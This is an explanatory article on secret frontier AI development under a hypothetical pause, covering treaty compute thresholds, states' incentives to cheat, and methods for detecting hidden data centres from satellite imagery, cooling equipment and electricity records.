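# Covert AI development under a pause or prohibition

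## What the argument claims and what counts as a covert project

Covert AI development is secret work on artificial intelligence after a law or an international agreement has forbidden it. The subject comes up in debates over a pause, which is a binding halt or cap on the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A pause with no set end is a prohibition. People who propose either one mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and think developers are on course to build it before anyone knows how to control it. Some critics accept that danger but argue that if the companies working in the open have to stop, the work will continue in hidden state, military or criminal projects, with fewer people watching.

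As of December 2026, no binding pause is in force. Proposals range from a US bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*) to OpenAI's call for laboratories to agree on limits that could loosen over time (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

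1. Some actors would continue frontier development after a pause took effect.
2. They could hide the work from the authorities that enforce the pause.
3. They could get far enough to matter before anyone found and stopped them.
4. Their work would have less oversight than the open work that the pause stops.
5. A pause could therefore raise the total risk from AI.

Some people who want to slow AI down accept a version of the argument. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, proposed a monitored US-China slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*. It decided against a complete and permanent pause partly because of covert projects. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains, "The longer the pause, the greater the risk of some defector secretly developing ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The group's other reason is that treaties end. The START agreements on US and Russian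 nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and if an AI treaty collapsed in the same way, the race might resume in worse conditions than today's. The group still calls a long pause a serious alternative.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who support a prohibition, acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that secret state-backed projects inside member countries could cause their proposed agreement to fail. They add that world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

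The premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. Even if hidden work continued, went far and had poor oversight, a pause could still lower total risk if the hidden work were less dangerous than the open work that stopped. A careless team with a hundredth of the world's AI chips may be less of a threat than several careful teams with the rest. A pause also doesn't cause a secret project that would exist anyway, although it could make that project matter more, because a project two years behind the frontier catches up if the frontier stands still. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. They expected that this might change as governments recognised the geopolitical stakes, which is one of their reasons for wanting an agreement early.

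The same premises also support milder conclusions than "do not pause". The AI Futures Project uses them to argue for a time limit, and Scher and colleagues use them to argue for inspections.

### Training, inference, weights and FLOP

Whether a project can stay hidden depends largely on how much computing it needs. A current AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. In training, a computer sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring how far the output is from the target, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The long initial stage is called pre-training, and any later training of the same model is called post-training. Inference means using the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer questions or carry out tasks.

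Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their research methods but advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, because a covert project could start from those weights.

The usual measure of a training run is its FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform. Hardware speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the two relate as distance does to speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and one H100-equivalent is that much capacity in whatever chips supply it. No large run reaches the full speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The fraction they achieve is their utilisation. So:

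training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s together perform 16 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15, operations per second. They would take about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. At the same utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second and would complete the run in three days. The table gives the formula's results for other cases.

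| H100s at 40% utilisation | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 10 months |

These times hold only if all the chips can work on one job over fast connections, and they leave out the trial runs and failures that come before a successful model. Scher and colleagues get a shorter time for 16 chips and 10^24 FLOP, two years instead of five, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast.

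### Two proposals for a pause

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Their November 2025 paper contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto over its decisions, and the agreement would have no end date.

The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the plan beforehand, open its code and data to review, use only techniques from an approved list, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public, so no authority could recall them. The draft instead forbids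 using more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train any model that predates the agreement.

A second set of rules concerns hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be registered and moved to a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. This limit supports the first set of rules, because a group that stays just under it can reach 10^22 FLOP in a few weeks at most but needs years to reach 10^24. The draft also restricts research that would make training cheaper or better, or that would make violations harder to detect.

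These limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues argue for low limits because no one knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year. If that rate continued for five years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start (3^5 = 243). A fixed cap without restrictions on research would therefore become ineffective within a few years.

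Plan A, which Axios covered in *First look* (9 July 2026), aims for a slowdown with only a short full stop. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the actions of the US and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, outlines it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones (the planners expect to find about 98.5%), and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. All new training pauses while the two countries negotiate. It then resumes under a ceiling on model capabilities, which they raise together until the mid-2030s. At that point they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans and use models of that level to work on safety. *AI 2027's author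 returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan also requires progress to be reversible, so if the deal breaks down, the computing capacity added since it began is destroyed.

Plan A thus has no fixed FLOP limit. A limit on ability is closer to what people worry about, and Scher and colleagues say they would also prefer one. They settled for a FLOP limit because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas an inspector can calculate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they ran.

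Other proposals set much higher limits than the MIRI draft does. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four name a threshold. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table below adds Plan A and converts limits on hardware speed into H100s at 16-bit speed.

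| Proposal | Forbids training above | Requires approval or a licence above | Rule on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training older models) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |
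| Plan A | No fixed figure; a joint ceiling on ability | No fixed figure | All AI chips in audited sites |

The evidence needed to support the secrecy argument depends on the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, a group with 17 undeclared H100s would be in violation. Such a group would be very hard to find, but it would need five years for each forbidden run, so it would be nearly harmless unless it had far better algorithms than anyone has today. Under *Keep the Future Human*, a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about ten months, and that many chips would be much harder to hide. Evidence that small clusters can escape notice therefore supports the claim that actors could hide, but it does not establish whether those actors could make enough progress to matter. Better algorithms would let small clusters get further. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the less computing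 a dangerous model needs, the more actors can violate an agreement.

### What makes a project covert

In a covert project, people do AI work that a pause forbids and hide its existence or purpose from those who enforce the pause. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis implies three places to look for one: existing chips that no one declared, new chips diverted before they reach a monitored site, and declared data centres, where a project can pass off forbidden work as permitted work on chips that inspectors have counted.

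The definition excludes some related cases, such as a country that refuses to join an agreement and builds large data centres in full view. That country would be breaking no promise and hiding nothing, and the difficulty for others would be stopping it. The MIRI draft proposes export controls on chips, then sanctions, and as a last resort what it calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes. It treats a country that leaves the agreement in much the same way, and requires it to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If an outsider hid its data centres for fear of such measures, its work would become covert for practical purposes, because the coalition claims a right to stop it and would first have to find it.

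Relocation is also distinct from secrecy, though people can easily confuse the two. If one country paused alone, companies could move staff and chips to places where the work remained lawful, and foreign competitors would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and that the next competitor might catch up a couple of years into a US-China agreement without enforcement elsewhere. Both estimates would hold even if every data centre were visible. They are reasons to make a pause international, but they have no bearing on whether anyone could hide a project from an international one.

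Classified work can be lawful. Armed forces and intelligence agencies own clusters well above 16 H100-equivalents, many of them unrelated to AI, and they will not want foreign inspectors inside. The MIRI draft lets the coalition's technical body agree on different methods for such sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access. The work stays secret from the public and mostly from other governments, but it is not covert as long as the authority knows that the chips exist and can confirm that they are not being used for anything forbidden. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may find the arrangement unfair.

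A company might accidentally pass 10^24 FLOP because it underestimated the size of a training run. Under the MIRI draft, a state that discovers such a run must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with approval. The overrun becomes a covert project only when someone decides to conceal it. Enforcers may not be able to tell an accident from a covert project at first, but the draft does not require them to, because any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence.

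The hardest case for the definition is a military laboratory that runs a permitted model for a secret purpose. Suppose it has 1,000 declared H100s and uses a model that predates the agreement to read intercepted messages. It tells inspectors that the chips are running inference but does not mention the messages. The purpose is secret, but the agreement does not forbid it, so this is lawful classified work.

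Small changes to the facts would change whether the project counts as covert. If the laboratory never declared the 1,000 chips, the project would be covert even if the model were harmless under the MIRI draft, which forbids hidden clusters of that size. If it declared the chips but secretly post-trained the model on its own intercepts, the answer would depend on how much compute the training used. The training would reach 10^22 FLOP, where reporting becomes mandatory, after seven hours, and 10^23 FLOP, where the ban begins, after three days.

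The laboratory might instead leave the weights unchanged and use the model to invent better training methods. That is restricted research, so the project is covert, even though the chips, the model and the electricity use are the same as when it was reading messages. Scher and colleagues say that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than how an existing one is being used. They were not greatly worried, because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance the field much by themselves. That judgement now looks dated, since Alexander places the rapid takeover of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, in early 2026.

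## Who would have a reason to continue in secret

A covert project needs people who expect to gain more from hidden work than from obeying the pause. Potential cheats differ in what they want and what they could lose, but people who make the secrecy argument tend to assume that some would be willing.

### Three threat actors

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists three groups that would have a reason to continue in secret: covert state projects, established AI organisations, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources.

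A state has the most to gain. Scher's example is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, run by people who are good at security. It might use hidden data centres, and inspectors might not know it exists. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists military advantage, strategic leverage and access to new markets among the possible rewards for being first. How much a pause increases these rewards depends on its design. In the online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project suggested that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under its plan, where declared work keeps advancing, but might gain one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. A state that is caught loses its rivals' restraint and may face sanctions or force, and it could lose control of what it builds even if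 it is never caught.

Established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek know how to build frontier models, but inspectors know where to find them, and Scher regards them as generally law-abiding. Their commercial motive for secrecy is also weak, because a company earns money from a model by selling access to it, and a model better than the rules allow would attract attention. Scher's proposed checks include testing models for unexplained gains in ability. A company might still want to use a forbidden model internally, or to have better methods ready for when the pause ends. But it would risk prosecution and the loss of its lawful business, which could keep serving existing models during the pause.

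Rogue academics may act out of ideology. Scher expects them to progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if at all. Some would presumably want credit for their discoveries, which is hard to get without publishing. Rogue academics would also risk prison, with no government to protect them. Criminal groups might want a powerful system too, but they may not be able to train one.

### How likely discovery has to be

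Suppose a state gains B if its project stays hidden and loses C if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping to the agreement. If d is the probability of detection, cheating pays on average only when

(1 − d) × B > d × C

The threat of discovery therefore deters the state when d is greater than B ÷ (B + C). With B = 10 and C = 40, the threshold is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. At exactly 20%, the expected gain (80% of 10) and the expected loss (20% of 40) are both 8. Inspectors could therefore deter the state even if they would miss almost four out of five secret projects.

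| Gain if undetected (B) | Cost if caught (C) | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | Above 20% |
| 10 | 10 | Above 50% |
| 100 | 40 | Above 71% |
| 1,000 | 40 | Above 96% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | Above 20% |

The fourth row is roughly the position of a state that thinks winning is worth almost any sacrifice. To deter it, inspectors would have to be nearly certain of catching it. Harsher punishment could bring the threshold back to 20% if C rose to 4,000, but a government that equates losing the race with national destruction already expects the worst that anyone could threaten. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models such a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a hostility coefficient. Under this formula, any secret advance makes the state more secure. However, the formula has no term for losing control of the AI, so it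 leaves out the main reason a state might hold back.

Making the project unlikely to succeed can also deter a state like this. In a post on the objection that countries would simply cheat, MIRI calls this deterrence by denial, as distinct from deterrence by punishment. If controls on chips and research left a hidden project with a 1% chance of winning the prize of 1,000, the attempt would be worth 10 on average, and with C at 40 the threshold would again be 20%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an agreement is more stable the less it raises the first defector's chance of winning.

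*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through a fuller version of the same calculation. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it goes undetected, but if it is caught, the other country resumes development and the resulting race leaves each with 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if undetected and loses it 1.5 if detected, so a chance of detection above about 32% deters it. The model includes no other punishment, and adding sanctions would lower that threshold. The payoffs are illustrative and aren't measurements of what any government wants.

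In this example, a 32% detection rate would give little protection against a state that cheated anyway, since its project would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. At the costs Gan assumes, the most monitoring the two countries would pay for gives a detection rate of about 49%.

Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's scenario, the trailing country needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused if it starts cheating when the pause begins. If it complies for two years first, it needs less than six months, because both countries' computing capacity has kept growing. The same monitoring would then have about a 17% chance of detecting the cheating in time, down from 32% at the start, which is low enough to make cheating worthwhile.

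### Would a frightened government cheat?

The inequality takes B as given, but a government that fears superintelligence should put a lower value on secretly building it. People in the AI Futures Project's discussion disagreed about how much this helps. One commenter thought that if the United States and China had the political will for Plan A, neither would probably want a covert project, because both would be afraid of AI. MIRI is also optimistic, because it expects that leaders who believed in the danger would accept invasive inspections and enforce the rules strictly.

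Another commenter replied that fear only affects where the two sides set the cap, and that wherever they set it, each can gain an advantage with a system slightly more powerful than the agreement allows. When someone objected that countries sometimes keep their word out of honour, the answer was that honour is a different reason from fear, and that honour and transparency may keep countries to an agreement but fear of AI won't.

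I find neither position right for every kind of agreement.

The reply is most convincing for a plan that lets both sides work right up to a ceiling, as Plan A does. A side that goes one step above the ceiling keeps the military or economic edge it gains, while the whole world shares the small added danger. A government can sincerely fear superintelligence and still think that one more step is safe. The MIRI draft, by contrast, sets its cap far below the systems that people fear, so a small violation gains little. A hidden project would have to go a long way towards superintelligence before it gave its leaders a decisive advantage.

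A state that fears an AI catastrophe enough may have no reason to continue in secret if its rival complies with the pause. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the value of winning with the harm of a catastrophe that kills or disempowers everyone. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that sees more than a 10% chance of it does better by pausing, even without the threat of inspections, provided that its rival pauses too. But if the rival builds, the state does better by building as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation is the best outcome for both sides, but a side will choose it only if it trusts the other to do the same.

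That makes it possible to test the dispute on a state that fears the technology and fears its rival's cheating more. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9 and a mutual pause 0. Suppose that any superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe, and that two builders are equally likely to finish first. The state's average results are:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
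| State complies | 0 | −2.6 |
| State cheats | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Cheating leaves the state 1.0 worse off if the rival is honest and 0.8 better off if the rival is cheating too. The state should therefore cheat if it thinks the rival is more than about 56% likely to be cheating. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% instead of 20%, that threshold falls to 19%. So the first commenter is right about a frightened state only if that state trusts its rival.

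Suspicion also explains why such a state might hide its project instead of leaving the agreement. If it were sure that the rival was cheating, it could withdraw and race openly. But when it is only half sure, a secret project lets it guard against cheating without ending a pause that the rival may be honouring. The rival can reason in the same way, and both may end up with hidden projects that neither wanted. The suspicion doesn't have to be correct. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. Inspections that find nothing are therefore useful too, because they give an honest state less reason to start a secret project.

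The country that is behind may have a stronger motive to continue than the leader does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. When the winner takes everything and the states are evenly matched, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state has an 88% chance of winning an equal race, it will pause whatever its rival does once that ratio passes about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until the ratio passes about 3.6. The paper calls the situation in between "subversion", where a cautious leader stops and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The model includes no inspectors or secrecy, so it shows who would be tempted to continue but not that they would act on the temptation.

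Two sides that fear the same danger can still disagree about the terms of a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead or who inspects military sites. A government that thinks it got a bad bargain has more reason to cheat on it. Leaders also may not want what is best for their country. A participant in the Plan A discussion pointed out that the deal could make Chinese citizens much richer while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to sign it. The response was that without the deal, those leaders would probably lose the race to the United States, which would endanger them more.

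### Work that moves and work that stops

Even where the motive to continue survives, a pause moves only some of the forbidden work into secrecy (displacement) and ends the rest (cessation). The secrecy argument depends on displacement. If a company closes its frontier research group and 20 of the group's 1,000 researchers join a hidden laboratory, the pause has displaced 2% of them, and the other 98% have stopped or moved to permitted work.

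Scher expects that most frontier research would stop if it became a crime, because most companies and individuals would obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the work would carry a stigma. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to about 1–10% of its level before the agreement. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. He doesn't derive it from data on earlier bans.

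Criminal penalties are more likely to deter companies and academics than states. Researchers at a company or university might fear prison, but a government that runs its own covert project won't prosecute its staff for working on it. It can pay them well and tell them the work is a patriotic duty.

A small remainder of researchers could also matter more than its size suggests. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, 500 of them would be 2.5%, which is within the 1–10% range. MIRI guesses that if the top 500 stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. A state that recruited those 500 and gave them enough chips could sustain progress at much more than 2.5% of the current rate.

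Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The threat of prison doesn't deter these systems, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. If Scher is right, a hidden project would need fewer willing researchers, and its main requirement would be chips.

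## What a large data centre reveals from outside

Chips are small enough to carry, but running tens of thousands of them together takes a large building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. Each of these leaves a signature, an observable trace that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Nearly all the public evidence on signatures comes from commercial sites that nobody is trying to hide, so it shows roughly the most that an outside observer can expect to see, and a disguised or underground site would show less.

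### From electricity to cooling equipment

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. An H100 and its share of the surrounding server draw roughly 1 kilowatt (kW), about as much as a small electric heater, so 10,000 of them give off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat while running.

Builders can't spread this heat out much, because the chips exchange data constantly and have to sit close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, describes a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips that is a little over two metres tall and half a square metre in cross-section. It uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans alone can't cool it, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries the heat out of the server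 rooms.

The heat then has to leave the building, usually in one of two ways. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, can move the heat into a second loop of water that runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. Alternatively, an air-cooled chiller sits outdoors and blows air over its own coils. Both methods need rows of large machines in the open air or on the roof.

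Cooling also uses electricity. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* attributes 60–80% of a data centre's non-computing power use to cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the total power capacity of large sites is 20–50% higher than their IT power, the capacity for computing equipment alone. A site with 100 MW of IT power therefore needs 120–150 MW in total, which requires a substation, on-site gas turbines or both. Most sites also have rows of diesel generators for emergencies.

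Large data centres typically take around two years to build. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Satellite images of a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, show land being cleared in November 2021, more than two years before the first building began operating. The warning can be much shorter, though. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days.

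### Why finding undeclared chips is the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten expect declared sites and the supply of new chips, two of the three places to look for a covert project, to remain controllable even if dangerous models come to need much less computing. Inspectors can monitor each declared chip and, if they still have doubts, cut the power to the whole facility. New chips come from very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Both fallbacks are drastic, and Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether they are technically possible, not whether governments would agree to them.

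Undeclared existing chips get harder to find as the threshold falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings of that size to check. But if the controls on new chips work, enforcers need to complete this search only once, when the agreement begins.

### What is visible at each size

The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis for the three smaller sizes. The top row describes a typical large commercial site.

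| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where similar equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Long rows of cooling towers or chillers | Other very large data centres and some heavy industry |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | An array of cooling towers, or a large chiller plant | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
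| 100 | About 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning condensers | Nearly half of US commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents has a lot of cooling equipment for the size of its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. An array of towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract an analyst's attention.

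Visibility drops steeply below this size because the type of equipment changes. Cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A designer of a 1 MW site would normally choose air-cooled chillers. About 3% of the almost six million commercial buildings in the US have central chillers, which leaves well over 100,000 candidates. At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits inside a 12-metre container with the same sort of air conditioning as a shop.

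The main test of these limits is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW), one of which was a small university cluster.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible. A program that could find half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that range, or about 3,200 to 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

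The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, which in a real search matters as much as the success rate. If analysts scanned a million buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have 1,000 innocent buildings to rule out. At one in a hundred, they would have 10,000. They could probably clear most of these with sharper images or property records, but a country might not accept thousands of inspections.

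### Estimating a site's power from its cooling units

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate how much computing it holds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers do this with commercial satellite images, local permits and company statements. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the capacity of each unit. From there:

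IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. The researchers calculate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. They often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

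Permits provide a check on estimates made from images. In an image of one building at Google's Omaha site, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow that works out at about 212 MW. The computers may use much less power than this, however, as Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building there only 79 MW of IT power. Ample spare cooling would explain the gap.

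Epoch AI's cooling model gave figures between 77% and 118% of other estimates, where those were available. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its researchers made a much larger error early on, when they mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

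Enforcing a pause does not require this much accuracy. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared site would be in violation whether it held 20,000 or 40,000 H100-equivalents.

A more serious weakness is that some large sites lack the usual outward signs. Amazon's standard data centre, though not designed to deceive inspectors, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space, but a covert project could use less dense racks in a bigger building.

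Koopmanschap and Barten cite an early estimate that the sites on Epoch AI's map held about 15% of the world's AI chips. The map has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it covered 44% of global AI computing capacity, across 86 sites, in September 2026. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI now lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

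The 46% figure is not the chance of finding a hidden site. The researchers concentrate on big data centres that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, so much of the remaining 54% is in places they haven't looked at closely. On the other hand, they learn of many sites from company announcements and news reports, and a covert project would make no announcements.

### Watching a known site and finding an unknown one

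The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares images of two large sites with what their owners and local authorities had said about them.

The first is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. When the developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, a free satellite image from the previous day showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In its next update, on 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

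The second site is Colossus in Memphis, where the analyst identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, cooling towers and chillers. The local utility had said one substation would supply 150 MW. Another was about the same size, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which matched the utility's announcement of a further 150 MW for the site.

In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. An inspector under a pause would make the same kind of comparison between a count and a legal limit. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and from better angles, but a state can close its airspace to them.

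Both sites were public knowledge before the study, so it shows how well images can monitor a known data centre but doesn't test whether anyone could find an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too generic for analysts to identify unless they already know the location. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic and would use satellites as a first filter for sites above 10 MW.

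Epoch AI's experience partly supports the optimists. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, its researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They also knew that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, but not where. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. But these searches covered only a business park and a county, and in Mississippi the researchers already knew what the buildings would look like.

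Searching a whole country is a much bigger job, and sorting the buildings in the satellite images would probably be harder than paying for them. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million, which a major government could easily afford, and the leading powers have their own satellites.

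Images of a finished building can't show which chips are inside or what they are running. This matters less under a pause with a register of declared sites, because analysts would only need to find a data centre that wasn't on the register. Inspectors could then ask to see inside.

Heat-sensing satellites might help show whether a site is running, but older ones are too coarse for most buildings. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) gives Landsat-8's thermal resolution as 100 metres, so each pixel covers 10,000 square metres, five times the footprint of a 10 MW data centre. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to detect heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but has not yet tested this.

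### What electricity records add

A utility can see a large data centre in its own records. Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night, but a data centre's load is high and nearly constant. Enforcers could search the records for this pattern and check whether each match belongs to a declared site.

Many other electricity customers have the same pattern of use, which makes a data centre hard to pick out. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories all run continuously. So do cryptocurrency mines, which are also buildings full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. That is about what 75,000 H100s would draw. The largest sites reach 500 MW.

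A search for 10 MW loads might be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount. Enforcers would also have to check mines and factories with similar loads. Most of these sites belong to well-known businesses that could explain what they use the power for. At 1 MW, the candidates include large hospitals, hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges. A 100 kW load does not stand out among the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone.

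Power records are most useful when combined with satellite images. A warehouse that looks normal from above but draws 10 MW all night would justify a closer look, as would a building with a row of cooling towers but a modest electricity bill. Combining the two doesn't help find small sites, because a 100 kW site doesn't stand out in either.

Power records belong to utilities, and a state running a covert project could order its utilities not to share them. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records. Satellite monitoring doesn't depend on the utilities' cooperation, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten treat power monitoring as a supplement to it.

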